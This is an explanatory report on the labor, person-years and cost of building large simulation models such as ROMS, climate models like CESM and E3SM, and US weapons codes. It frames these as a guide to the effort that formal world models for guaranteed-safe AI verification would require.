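# The labor and cost of building and maintaining large simulation models and knowledge bases

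## What has to be built, and how its effort is counted

A simulation model is a program that computes how part of the world, such as an ocean, a reactor core or the air around a wing, changes over time. A knowledge base stores facts and rules, called assertions, in a logical language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Teams of specialists have spent years, sometimes decades, working on a single model or knowledge base, and the records of that labor are patchy.

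Those records now matter to a debate about AI safety. Some researchers want a powerful AI system to act only when there is a mathematical proof that its actions are safe. To verify a system "we first need to model it", Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research program that pursues this idea. If safety proofs need a formal model of the world, the best available guide to how much work it would take is the history of climate models, engineering simulation codes and hand-built knowledge bases, which are the nearest things anyone has finished.

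### The proposal and its world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its general form. Its approach surrounds the AI system with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that outsiders can check, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

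The words "relative to the world model" matter because, without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. From here on, "world model" means a description of a domain that predicts what follows from a given action. It is formal if it is written in a language with exact semantics, so that people can inspect it and prove statements about it.

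A world model can cover only part of the world, and the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give differ enormously in size. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the world model is a set of constraints on the program's inputs plus a list of what an attacker can do. That might fill a few pages. For an AI that designs climate interventions, it is a model of how the climate behaves under them. For an AI that gives medical advice, it is a model of the human body.

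Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of making a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- **Level 1:** A trained simulator predicts outcomes, but nobody can read its workings.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learning system generates models of cause and effect with probabilities attached. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written.
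- **Level 3:** Human experts in the domain have audited every part of the causal models, which a machine may have drafted.
- **Level 4:** The models come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics, meaning that they drop detail without ruling out anything the physics allows.
- **Level 5:** There is again no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

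The human labor required differs by level. At Level 1 most of the cost is data and computing, at Level 3 it is the time experts spend reading, and at Level 4 a person or a machine has to write proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write an adequate model by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable. They cite aircraft and self-driving car controllers, and note that scientists already use hand-made simulators of epidemics and particle physics. They doubt that fully manual work could be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those systems, they would have machines learn the model, or have language models write it as a probabilistic program (one that includes random choices with stated probabilities). A single system can combine strict models of its sensors with looser models of the society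 around it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it for use in proofs. Such agents would learn much of what people would otherwise write by hand. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could finish such models in time for them to be useful.

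The British program has dropped its plan to train specialized AI systems and put the effort into tools that general ones can use. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the program's funder, ARIA, Dalrymple explained the change by saying that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Ammann reports that the change moved £18 million and that the first applications are in cybersecurity, where the "world" consists largely of software and hardware. Climate, epidemics and the economy remain more distant applications, for which verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

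### Three kinds of checking

One example is a water tank with a floor of 2 square meters and a rim 2 meters high. A controller reads the water level every 10 seconds and shuts the inlet valve whenever the reading is 1.8 meters or more. The world model consists of one equation and one bound. The equation is that the level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area. The bound is that an open valve admits at most 0.01 cubic meters a second. The specification is that the level never exceeds 2 meters.

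*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a written specification. Between two readings, the water level in the tank can rise by at most 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.05 meters. The controller leaves the valve open only after a reading below 1.8 meters, so a tank that starts below that level never reaches 1.85 meters. This argument covers every possible history of water use, which no finite set of tests could do.

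*Code verification* means checking that a simulation solves its own equations correctly, usually by testing. Suppose an engineer also writes a program to simulate the tank. With the outlet closed and the valve fully open, the equation gives a rise of 0.5 meters in 100 seconds. If the program prints 0.4, it has a bug, which the engineer can find without seeing the tank.

*Validation* means checking that a model's predictions match the real world for the model's intended use. For this the engineer does need the tank, and a flow meter. If the supply pressure surges at night and the inflow reaches 0.05 cubic meters a second, the level can rise 0.25 meters between readings, to 2.05 meters, and the tank floods. The proof's reasoning is still correct, but the bound it assumed for the inflow was too low.

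One defense is a conservative model, which allows at least every behavior the real system can show. If the engineer raises the assumed inflow to 0.03, the level still stays below 1.95 and the proof succeeds. The tank model is already conservative about outflow. It allows any outflow, including none, so nobody has to predict when people will open their taps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior the same way, by specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to establish safety for every one of them. This can save a great deal of modeling work, but a model that allows too much makes safety unprovable. Above an assumed inflow of 0.04, the tank proof fails, and the engineer has to redesign the controller or measure the pipe.

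Small errors in a model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank controller takes 8,640 readings a day, so an error rate of one in ten thousand per reading would leave a one-day proof with a guaranteed probability of only about 42 percent. Ammann expects that as proof search becomes easy, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. If so, much of the remaining human labor will go into validation.

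### Counting effort

The common unit of effort is the person-year, the work one person does in a year. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years.

The most direct way to count effort is from staff records that show who worked on the model, for how long, and for what share of their time. Such records exist for some climate models, but they become unreliable when contributors are volunteers or when the same scientists build a model and use it for research.

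Budgets are easier to find, but converting them to labor requires assuming a cost per person-year. If that cost is a salary of $95,000, a budget of $10 million pays for about 105 person-years. One common convention is to multiply the salary by 2.4 to cover buildings, equipment and administration, in which case the same budget pays for about 44.

Any count of effort has to separate first construction from upkeep, which is all the work needed after first release to keep a model correct, current and running. Staff lists and budgets for a model in daily use tend to mix the two.

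Where neither kind of record exists, people estimate from the size of the code. The usual measure is source lines of code, the lines of a program excluding blanks and comments. The best-known way to turn lines into labor is COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, a family of formulas fitted to past software projects. Its simplest version, basic COCOMO, has two equations:

$$\text{person-months} = 2.4 \times (\text{thousands of lines})^{1.05}$$

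$$\text{calendar months} = 2.5 \times (\text{person-months})^{0.38}$$

With the exponent 1.05, large programs take slightly more work per line than small ones, so twice the code takes about 2.07 times the work. The exponent 0.38 reflects the larger teams on larger jobs, so twice the work takes only about 30 percent longer.

### A worked example: the ocean model ROMS

ROMS is an ocean model whose code is free to download. The administrator of its user forum, arango, in *ROMS development cost according to the SCC program*, ran a line counter over the code and posted the result as "a little bit of fun trivia". The count came to 904,695 source lines. Basic COCOMO then gives

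$$2.4 \times 904.695^{1.05} \approx 3{,}052 \text{ person-months, or } 254 \text{ person-years,}$$

$$2.5 \times 3{,}052^{0.38} \approx 53 \text{ months.}$$

That means an average team of 58 people working for almost four and a half years. At $95,000 a year and the overhead factor of 2.4, the cost is about $58 million. Arango added that real salaries would make the cost much higher.

These figures rest on a default setting. The documentation of the counter, *Sloc Cloc and Code (scc)*, gives constants for three classes of project. "Organic" projects have small teams and a well-understood problem that people have solved before. "Embedded" projects demand the most complexity, creativity and experience, and "semi-detached" ones lie in between. The ROMS estimate used the organic constants. With the other two sets, the same 904,695 lines give very different amounts of labor:

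| Project class | Person-years | Calendar months | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 254 | 53 | 58 |
| Semi-detached | 512 | 53 | 116 |
| Embedded | 1,059 | 51 | 247 |

The labor grows fourfold while the schedule hardly changes, because the formulas add people. A formal world model of a hard domain looks more like an embedded project than an organic one. The formulas don't account for whether a project could find 247 qualified ocean modelers.

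### Why lines of code mislead

The COCOMO cost model grew out of a complaint in 1976, when a division manager at the American contractor TRW told the engineer Barry Boehm about signing software proposals for more than $50 million when nobody could explain why the figure was not $30 million or $100 million. Boehm's group built a model from local data. Its estimates for 20 projects fell within 30 percent of the actual cost, with one outlier, according to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which Boehm co-wrote. Boehm later published COCOMO with data from 63 projects, all dating from 1970 to 1980. Programming has since changed, and *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced COCOMO's second version, acknowledges that the original had increasing trouble with several kinds of software, including programs that grow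 by gradual evolution, as many research models have.

Lines also differ in what they contain. Of the ROMS lines, 431,674 are counted as Fortran, the language of most ocean and climate models. Another 201,832 are labeled "Autoconf", after a tool that prepares software for compiling, and a few hundred are documentation. The Fortran alone would give about 117 person-years, less than half the estimate for the full count. That is probably too low, since some of the 247,172 lines in header files may also be model code. Even within the model code, a line that closes a loop counts as much as one that encodes how turbulence mixes heat downward.

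Basic COCOMO also treats every line as new work, including lines copied from elsewhere in the program or taken from another project. The scc counter has switches to drop duplicate files and machine-generated ones, but the ROMS run used neither. It can also count only distinct lines, which reduces the count for the C code of Redis, a widely used database, from 267,353 to 149,892. Ports, which translate an existing program into another language or onto other hardware while keeping its behavior, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Developers writing a port have a reference implementation, a trusted existing program whose outputs show whether the new version is right, but the formula estimates the same effort as if they had started from nothing.

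The effort that a line count leaves out may be larger still. Before anyone could write ROMS, oceanographers had to work out which equations to solve and which processes to approximate, and a line count includes none of that research. Boyter, who wrote the counter, makes a similar point in *Sloc Cloc and Code* (2026), which says that COCOMO doesn't account for the effort that went into knowing what to write. For a world model of a domain that science understands poorly, that effort could be most of the work.

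Boyter thinks COCOMO is unsuitable for AI-written code. He ran it on a C compiler that AI agents had written for Anthropic, and it estimated that the job would take 19 people 27 months and cost $5.85 million. The agents took two weeks and cost about $20,000 in computing charges. Boyter's replacement formula, also based on code size, estimated only $387 at its default settings. It came close to the real bill only after he entered the number of working sessions, which he knew because Anthropic had published it. The final size of code is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts it took, whether people or machines wrote it.

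### How far estimates and records diverge

Menzies and colleagues print the size and actual effort of 17 NASA projects from the years up to 2010, which allows a direct test. Applied to all 17, basic COCOMO with the organic constants gives between about 0.1 and 1.6 times the recorded effort. Four estimates land within 30 percent of the truth. Eight are less than half of it. Five of the projects are close to one another in size, and they show where the trouble lies:

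| Thousands of lines | Actual person-months | Basic COCOMO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 3,292 | 450 |
| 155 | 789 | 479 |
| 159 | 1,048 | 492 |
| 170 | 552 | 527 |
| 173 | 329 | 537 |

The smallest of the five programs took ten times as much labor as the largest. Writing all the lines counted in ROMS would have taken about 2,000 person-years at the slowest pace among the 17 projects (about 37 lines per person-month) and 143 person-years at the fastest (about 526 lines). Neither figure is a serious estimate for an ocean model, but the wide range is a reason for caution when estimating labor from line counts.

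The newer COCOMO II accounts for such differences with 22 ratings in addition to size, including the team's experience, the product's complexity and the reliability it needs. Menzies and colleagues calculate that, for a program of fixed size, the highest possible estimate is at least 856 times the lowest. They also compared COCOMO II with estimates based on line counts alone, withholding one project at a time and predicting its effort. COCOMO II was more accurate on three of four data sets. On the fourth, which covered 17 NASA projects, the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable, and COCOMO II's typical error was more than a third of the error from using the effort of a randomly chosen past project as the estimate. None of the more modern methods in the study ranked above COCOMO II.

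Estimates can also be too high. Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested COCOMO and three other models on 15 finished business projects from one consulting firm. The average errors ranged from 85 to 772 percent, many of them between 500 and 600. An estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low, so averages above that must come from large overestimates. After Kemerer adjusted the models to the firm's history, the best one explained 88 percent of the variation in effort.

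That adjustment requires a set of finished projects of the same kind, and none exists for formal world models of large domains. Kemerer could also count the lines of finished code. He warned that line counts estimated before a project begins are likely to be much less accurate, and anyone pricing a world model today has to guess its length before applying any formula.

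## Climate models: code size, person-years and money

A climate model predicts what follows from an action, such as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so it is a world model in the sense used here. It isn't a formal one, because scientists judge it by comparing its results with observations, and nobody has proved theorems about what it will do. Climate models are still a good place to start, because researchers have counted the code of many of them, and labor estimates or budgets exist for a few.

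### What a climate model contains

A climate model consists of smaller models, called components, for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Each component divides its part of the planet into a grid of cells. In *The Software Architecture of Global Climate Models*, Alexander and Easterbrook give a typical cell width of about 100 kilometers and time steps of minutes to hours. At each step, the program computes new values for wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities in every cell from the old values in that cell and its neighbors.

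Some of this computation solves the equations of fluid motion, which physicists have known since the nineteenth century. The rest relies on parameterizations, approximate formulas for processes that are too small for the grid or too complicated to compute directly. A 100-kilometer cell is too coarse to represent a thundercloud 10 kilometers wide, so the program uses the cell's average temperature and humidity to estimate how much cloud it holds and how much rain falls. Scientists have to work out these formulas from observations and experiments. Finer grids reduce the need for them but require much more computing. Going from 100-kilometer cells to 1-kilometer cells takes 10,000 times as many columns of air and roughly 100 times as many time steps, or about a million times the work.

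Most of the code goes into the approximations. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) includes a count, from November 2023, of the core code of fv3atm, the atmosphere component of a US government weather model. Of its 376,578 lines, 42,387 are for the equations of motion and 334,191 are for the physics approximations. The equations of motion, which follow from long-established laws, therefore take up about 11 percent of the code. The physics code includes alternative schemes for the same process, so a single forecast uses fewer lines. The same count found 5,417 lines in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past weather data. Nearly everything GraphCast has learned is in its numerical weights, which the line count doesn't include and an expert can't read.

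Components often use different grids, so they can't use each other's output directly. A separate program, the coupler, passes heat, water and other quantities between them. Its main loop typically runs each component in turn for one time step and then updates the exchanges.

### How large the code is

Tinetti and Méndez (2014), in *Climate Models*, spent more than a year obtaining source code from modeling groups and then measured the Fortran in 16 models. Seven of them give an idea of the range:

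| Model | Home institution | All lines | Without blanks and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESM1 | National Center for Atmospheric Research, US | 1,370,578 | 803,022 |
| HadGEM3 | Met Office, UK | 737,326 | 439,393 |
| MPI-ESM-LR | Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, Germany | 477,682 | 283,041 |
| ModelE | NASA Goddard Institute, US | 379,860 | 278,563 |
| IPSL | Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace, France | 374,766 | 180,997 |
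| GFDL-CM2.1 | Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, US | 288,153 | 146,218 |
| INM-CM4 | Institute for Numerical Mathematics, Russia | 91,337 | 73,946 |

*Mind the hubris* (2022), a paper on the dangers of overcomplicated models, gives the average size of a global climate model as 500,000 lines of Fortran. The average for the 16 models is close to that, at 459,000, if blanks and comments are counted, but 262,000 if they are not. COCOMO's input is source lines without blanks or comments, so using the 500,000 figure may roughly double the labor estimate.

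These counts cover everything in each code base, including options that a given run leaves out. In *The software architecture of climate models*, Alexander and Easterbrook (2015) stripped the unused options from eight models, then counted the remaining lines without blanks or comments. They removed the options because an earlier count of theirs had mostly reflected how many options each model offered. Among the six full climate models, the largest still had seven times as much code as the smallest. The other two were simplified models that run fast enough for very long simulations. The largest full model had 20 times as much code as the smaller of these two.

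The code also keeps growing. The Unified Model, which the UK Met Office uses for both weather forecasts and climate research, grew from 100,000 lines in 1993 to nearly 1 million in 2008, an average of about 60,000 lines a year, as Alexander and Easterbrook report in *Response to Reviewers* (2015). They attribute most of the growth to new physical processes and more sophisticated treatment of existing ones. The number of files only tripled, so a lot of the new code went into existing files, and some of it probably just adds options. The American family of models in the table grew quickly too. CCSM3, two generations before CESM1, had 186,143 lines without blanks and comments, less than a quarter as many as CESM1.

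Growth of this kind makes it hard to say when a climate model is finished, and therefore what it took to build. Any estimate of the labor depends on the years chosen.

### What twenty years of development cost

In 2010 Steve Easterbrook, the University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the architecture study, informally estimated the cost of a leading climate model. He warned that the cost was almost impossible to calculate because modelers find out what to build by doing research.

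He first calculated an upper bound by counting everybody at a typical modeling laboratory, about 200 people including technicians and administrators. Most of the models he had looked at had been under steady development for twenty years or more, which gives 200 × 20 = 4,000 person-years. He assumed an average cost of $150,000 per person-year including overheads, for a total of $600 million.

He based his estimate of computing costs on the German climate computing center in Hamburg, which served only climate modeling. Its budget was about €30 million a year, which added $600 million over twenty years, counting euros as dollars. The center's latest supercomputer had cost €35 million. Replacing it every five years, with extra money for data storage, added about $200 million.

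Then he asked modelers in Paris over lunch, and they estimated that about 50 people a year worked on actual development, or 1,000 person-years in total. He cut the computing cost by the same factor of four, reasoning that a laboratory might spend 5 to 10 percent of its computing capacity on automatic tests and another 10 to 20 percent on validation runs of versions in development.

| | Whole laboratory | Development only |
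|---|---|---|
| People per year | 200 | 50 |
| Person-years over 20 years | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Salaries and overheads | $600 million | $150 million |
| Computing | $800 million | $200 million |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $350 million |

Nobody checked these numbers against staff records. The step from 4,000 to 1,000 person-years matters most, and it depends on a few experts' judgment about which research a model needs and which merely uses it. Easterbrook also knew of a cheaper case at the Canadian climate center, where the modeling team was a tenth of the size, though its model had fewer features and shared much of its code with the national weather service. He still thought the cost there would exceed $100 million, because a smaller team doesn't reduce the cost of computing.

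The US Department of Energy has been developing the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, or E3SM, since October 2014, with staff from eight national laboratories and from universities. The department's yearly budget for Earth system model development rose from $35 million in 2017 to $49 million in 2023, totaling $302 million over the seven years, according to Davis and Bertagna's *Project Update from Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM)* (2023). These figures exclude the contribution of the department's computing office. In 2022 the department also announced $70 million for seven projects to speed up E3SM's development, according to CleanTechnica's *U.S. DOE* (2022). The yearly figures may already include some or all of that money.

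At Easterbrook's $150,000 per person-year, $302 million pays for about 2,000 person-years. At the $228,000 in salary and overhead used in the ROMS estimate, it pays for about 1,300. The budget therefore supports 190 to 290 people a year, which is much closer to the size of his whole laboratory than to the 50 people from Paris.

The comparison is inexact because E3SM is the main project in this budget but not the only one, and the money also pays for university research and large simulation campaigns. On the other hand, E3SM's developers began with the code of CESM and still took three and a half years to reach their first release, in April 2018. Judging by the E3SM figures, 1,000 person-years seems a reasonable or even low estimate for a leading model, and $350 million seems low if the work has to happen in one decade instead of two.

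### Copying a model that already works

Easterbrook also asked what it would cost to rewrite an existing climate model from scratch, using what scientists already know. He said his guess was that five scientists and five scientific programmers could do it in about five years, including testing and validation. That is 50 person-years, or $7.5 million in salaries at his rate, compared with 1,000 person-years for the original.

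The guess is plausible for a moderately sized model. Basic COCOMO with the organic constants gives 47 person-years for the 180,997 lines of the French model in the table, and 224 person-years for CESM1's 803,022 lines. To rewrite CESM1 in 50 person-years, a team would have to write about 1,340 lines per person-month, two and a half times the fastest pace among the 17 NASA projects that Menzies and colleagues list. For the largest models, the original development may therefore have taken closer to five times as much labor as a rewrite would, unless it took far more than 1,000 person-years, which is possible given the E3SM budget.

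If the twentyfold gap is roughly right, typing in and testing the final program accounts for about 5 percent of the labor. Much of the rest must have gone into working out what to write, which line counts don't measure. This fits how modelers work, since scientists have written most of the code themselves, and decisions about what to add are "tightly bound with exploration of scientific research questions", as Easterbrook wrote in *Code Design and Quality Control* (2011).

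E3SM's *Decadal Vision (2026–2035)* (2026) attributes the "historically slow progress" of Earth system models to persistent errors in how they represent processes smaller than the grid. Writing more code wouldn't remove those errors. The project hopes to find better approximations by training AI on detailed simulations of small areas, and to build a model that combines physics and AI over the coming decade. It also plans to automate tuning, in which modelers adjust uncertain constants until the simulated climate looks right. The plan describes this work as currently slow and subjective.

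Not all of the missing 950 person-years went into discovery. Over twenty years a team also replaces old components, moves the program to new computers and fixes bugs, and a team copying the final version would skip most of that work. Modelers also take many of their equations from papers published by scientists elsewhere, whose labor isn't included in either figure. It isn't clear which of these errors in the estimate is larger.

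The closest thing to a real test in 2010 was ICON, a new model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Its developers divided the globe into triangles derived from a twenty-sided solid, so they needed new methods for the equations of motion. Over eight years, the team had grown from a couple of people to about a dozen. If it grew steadily, that would come to about 56 person-years, already more than Easterbrook's guess for a complete copy. The model was still far from finished, even though the team was reusing much of the physics code from its predecessor, ECHAM.

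Much of the early work on ICON was research into the new grid rather than copying, so its history mostly shows how much work a rewrite takes when a team changes one fundamental choice along the way. By 2018 the German Weather Service was using ICON for its global forecasts and the Max Planck Institute was using it as a climate model, according to *Climate, weather, space weather* (2018).

Moving an existing model to unfamiliar hardware can also take more than five years. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) describes an eight-year effort that involved moving a million-line Earth system model to a supercomputer with a different architecture. The team could check its work against the original program throughout.

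Easterbrook also objected to his own figure because climate science would advance during the five years of copying, leaving the finished copy five years out of date. At the Unified Model's rate of growth, the copy would lack about 300,000 lines added to the original in that time. Keeping up would require paying for the research as well, and he concluded that nobody could replace a state-of-the-art climate model for much less than it cost to develop.

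That conclusion applies to models at the front of the science. A safety proof may not need the newest treatment of clouds if wide margins of error make an older one conservative. A copy five years behind could then be good enough, and the lower figure would be the relevant one. Copying a model wouldn't establish how wide the margins should be, so somebody would still have to work that out.

### Borrowed components and the code that joins them

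Few modeling groups write all their own code. The Canadian model UVic, one of the two simplified models in the architecture study, uses land code from the Hadley Centre, the Met Office's climate research center, and an ocean component originally written by GFDL, an American laboratory. Large groups borrow code too. CESM's ocean and sea ice components come from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The French and German models share a coupler called OASIS, and several groups use NEMO, an ocean model maintained by a consortium of five European institutions. HadGEM2-ES, the British model in the study, was written almost entirely in-house, but Alexander and Easterbrook report that the Met Office was adding NEMO, OASIS and the Los Alamos sea ice code to the next version.

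Climate laboratories borrow code from each other, which makes the labor hard to count. Adding up the person-years of several laboratories double-counts the work on components they share, while one laboratory's records leave out the work behind the code it borrowed. Borrowing also means that a newcomer could get much of a climate model without writing it. But borrowed code rarely fits as it is, so the receiving group usually modifies it to suit its own model. As the changes build up, the two versions diverge, and later improvements to one become harder to apply to the other.

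Shared code also weakens the common practice of checking models by comparing their results. Researchers have found that models from the same laboratory, or with the same atmosphere or ocean component, tend to produce similar climates. When two such models agree, the second adds less evidence than an independent one would.

Joining the components is a substantial job. In the American models CESM and GISS, each component connects only to the central coupler. A group can swap one ocean model for another with little effort, but the coupler has to handle exchanges among four or five components. The British, French and German models connect only the atmosphere and the ocean to the coupler. They place the land code inside the atmosphere code and the sea ice code inside the ocean code, which is simpler when the paired components share a grid but makes each one harder to replace.

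Sea ice shows why no standard solution exists. It moves with the ocean and changes shape at every time step, so its border with the water is hard to define in software. GFDL's developers treat sea ice as a layer over the whole ocean, whether or not ice is present. Everything that passes between air and sea goes through that layer, even in the tropics. This arrangement is so little known elsewhere that several outside scientists insisted the diagram of GFDL's model was wrong when they saw it.

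Alexander and Easterbrook told a referee who doubted the coupler's importance that it makes up a significant part of both the code and the development effort. They added that a group can't easily hand the work to ordinary software engineers. People who write couplers need to understand the science in each component, how supercomputers behave, and which scientific questions a given design will make harder to study. A world model assembled from existing models of, say, an epidemic, a hospital system and an economy would probably need similar specialists, and there may not be many of them.

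### Who can get the code, and how readable it is

A team can make Easterbrook's cheap copy only if it has the original code, which outsiders don't have for most climate models. García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, tried to obtain the code of every model in the first six completed rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which groups around the world run the same experiments. They looked for downloads, then wrote to or telephoned the institutions. They obtained the code of 59 of 262 individual models, and of 18 of the 121 that couple several components.

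Researchers who tried to collect the models' code recovered none from the first two rounds, because nobody had preserved it. They suspect that the usual obstacles for later models are licenses and uncertainty about who owns parts that came from other groups. Some institutions would presumably give a government program access to their code if it offered money. Without that access, a team copying one of the other 103 coupled models would have to work from published papers and would probably need more than five years.

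Fortran accounts for more than three quarters of the files in 15 of the 18 coupled models. García-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute its persistence to the size of past investment, which leads groups to extend existing code instead of rewriting it. To formalize such a model, someone would first have to translate it into a language suited to proof, or build proof tools for Fortran that can handle programs of this size.

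They also ran their own program, FortranAnalyser, on the code. It reads source files without running them and scores each from 0 to 10 for features such as comments, explicit variable declarations and the depth of nested loops. The models scored between 2.8 and 4.6. These scores measure style and structure. Counts of known defects are a better guide to correctness, because a well-commented formula for rainfall can still be wrong. Low scores matter more for a world model that human experts are supposed to audit in full, because tangled code with few comments takes longer to read.

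Tinetti and Méndez had found similar problems in their 16 models. One routine in CESM1 is 11,975 lines long, and one in HadGEM3 takes 378 inputs. About 2,700 of the roughly 51,000 routines contain so many branching paths that they count as "untestable" on a common engineering scale, though Tinetti and Méndez don't fully accept that label. All 16 models also used at least one feature that has been declared obsolete in the Fortran standard or removed from it.

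Some of this is fairly easy to fix. After an assessment with FortranAnalyser, the French model's score rose from 3.97 in the fifth round to 4.64 in the sixth, the highest of any model in the 2026 study.

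## Engineering simulation codes: weapons, reactors and aircraft

Engineers sometimes need a simulation to support a specific decision, such as whether an old nuclear warhead would still work or whether a fighter aircraft is ready for mass production. These simulations are closer than climate models to what a safety proof would require, because someone in authority must accept the simulation before anyone acts on its results.

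### Weapons codes after the end of testing

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. Four years later the Department of Energy launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, or ASCI, at its Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. The program was to develop the computers and simulation codes needed to certify the country's weapons without further tests. Livermore and Los Alamos had simulated weapons since the 1950s, but the new codes had to work in three dimensions, include better physics and run on a new kind of machine with thousands of processors.

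Douglass Post, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Richard Kendall studied six of the code projects using six years of records. Post and Votta (2005) summarize the findings in *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm*. The projects had almost identical requirements and goals but took different approaches, so they allow an unusually fair comparison of ways to build a large simulation. Post and Kendall named each project after a bird to keep it anonymous.

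Senior managers set milestones for the ends of 1999, 2000 and 2001. Egret and Jabiru met all of them. Both had well-led teams and had begun about five years before the others. Hawk and Kite started in mid-1996 and missed their first milestones. Managers then set more realistic goals, and by 2004, eight years after they began, both were starting to succeed.

The other two projects, Finch and Gull, did not succeed. The Finch team tried to combine three existing codes and underestimated how hard it would be to connect processes at very different scales. Gull turned into an overly ambitious computer research project. Managers stopped both and moved their resources to the remaining four.

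ASCI could tolerate those failures because its managers had always planned to narrow the six projects to three or four. A program that funded only one world model of a domain would have no other to fall back on if that one failed. Post and Votta expected most other large simulation projects to fail more often than ASCI's, since few institutions had as much money or experience as the weapons laboratories.

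### How many people, and for how long

Post and Votta conclude that a staff of 15 to 30 needs about eight years to develop a three-dimensional weapons simulation, or 120 to 240 person-years. *Lessons Learned from ASCI* (Post, 2004) puts the minimum team lower, at 10 to 20 people, for a code that could barely simulate a nuclear explosion in three dimensions. For large scientific codes in general, *Mitigating the risks facing large-scale computational science* (Post, 2005) gives 10 to 30 people working for 5 to 10 years, or 50 to 300 person-years.

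Post's 2004 slides also list six ASCI codes under their laboratory names, with the size of each team and the age of each project when its first milestone fell due. Multiplying team size by age gives a rough figure for labor:

| Code | Lines of code | Team | Age in years | Person-years | Met first milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI B (Livermore) | 490,000 | 22 | 9 | 198 | Yes |
| Crestone (Los Alamos) | 314,000 | 12 | 8 | 96 | Yes |
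| Blanca (Los Alamos) | 200,000 | 35 | 8 | 280 | No |
| Antero (Los Alamos) | 300,000 | 17 | 4 | 68 | No |
| ASCI A (Livermore) | 184,000 | 20 | 3 | 60 | No |
| Shavano (Los Alamos) | 500,000 | 8 | 3.5 | 28 | No |

The person-year figures are accurate only if each team stayed the same size throughout, which is unlikely. Some teams must also have started with a lot of existing code. Shavano's eight people would have had to work at nearly three times the pace of the fastest NASA project that Menzies and colleagues list to write all 500,000 lines in 28 person-years.

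With its organic constants, basic COCOMO roughly predicts the labor for the two successful codes. It gives 84 person-years for Crestone and 134 for ASCI B, compared with 96 and 198 in the table. The embedded constants, which seem better suited to such a hard problem, give 297 for Crestone, about three times the table's figure. One likely reason for the overestimate is that the teams inherited decades of work on the physics.

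The formula predicts the schedule much less accurately. It predicts that 29 people would finish Crestone in just under three years, but 12 people took eight years. For ASCI B, it predicts 39 people and about three and a half years, but 22 people took nine years.

The laboratories' managers were similarly overoptimistic. According to Post, they asked for eight years of work in three and a half, then changed the requirements six months before the deadline. When projects missed their milestones, managers blamed the code teams and in some cases punished them. Morale collapsed and the teams shrank. Post worked at one of the laboratories, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but his figures support his account of the schedule. None of the three projects younger than five years met its first milestone, whatever the size of its team.

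Post thinks the schedule is hard to shorten because development can go no faster than people can think through the problems, and only so many people can coordinate their work on one code. He starts his schedule estimates with function points, a weighted count of a program's inputs, outputs, files and interfaces. Crestone had about 2,900, which an industry rule converts into about 42 months. Post multiplied this by 1.6 to allow for secrecy, unstable new computers and the need to invent algorithms. He then added time for hiring, security clearances and learning, which could take up to a year and a half, and got a total of 6.7 years for Crestone.

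Time alone wasn't enough for a project to succeed. Blanca was eight years old and had the largest team of the six projects in Post's table, but it missed its milestone. Post's summary covers only the other five projects and links the two successes to their being at least eight years old.

### A $100 million failure

Post also describes a Los Alamos project that cost about $100 million, took more than half of the laboratory's spending on code development, and became "a massive failure". He blames its large component of computer science research. He doesn't name the project, but Blanca fits, with 35 of the 72 people working on the four Los Alamos codes in his table. The description also matches Gull, the project that had become computer research. If it was Blanca, the cost comes to about $360,000 per person-year, well above the $228,000 in the ROMS estimate.

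Post advised using modern but proven software methods and putting the effort into physics and mathematics. He thought it was hard enough to put better physics on machines that changed every two years without also inventing new ways to write software. The successful teams built on earlier codes and prototypes, planned the work in detail, tested it and paid attention to what users needed.

Anyone building a large formal world model would find this advice difficult to follow, because researchers are still developing the modeling languages and proof tools. The project would combine a hard modeling problem with a hard computer science problem. A more cautious approach would be to develop the tools on small domains first and start the large model only once they work, but that would delay the start of the large model.

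### The program around the codes

The code teams accounted for a small part of ASCI's cost. Post put total spending at about $6 billion by early 2004. The six teams in his table had 114 people in total. Employing that many people for eight years, at $360,000 a year each, would cost about $330 million, or 5 percent of the total. The rest paid for supercomputers, networks, software tools, physics models and other code work. Counting only the people who write the main program therefore leaves out most of what is needed to make it usable.

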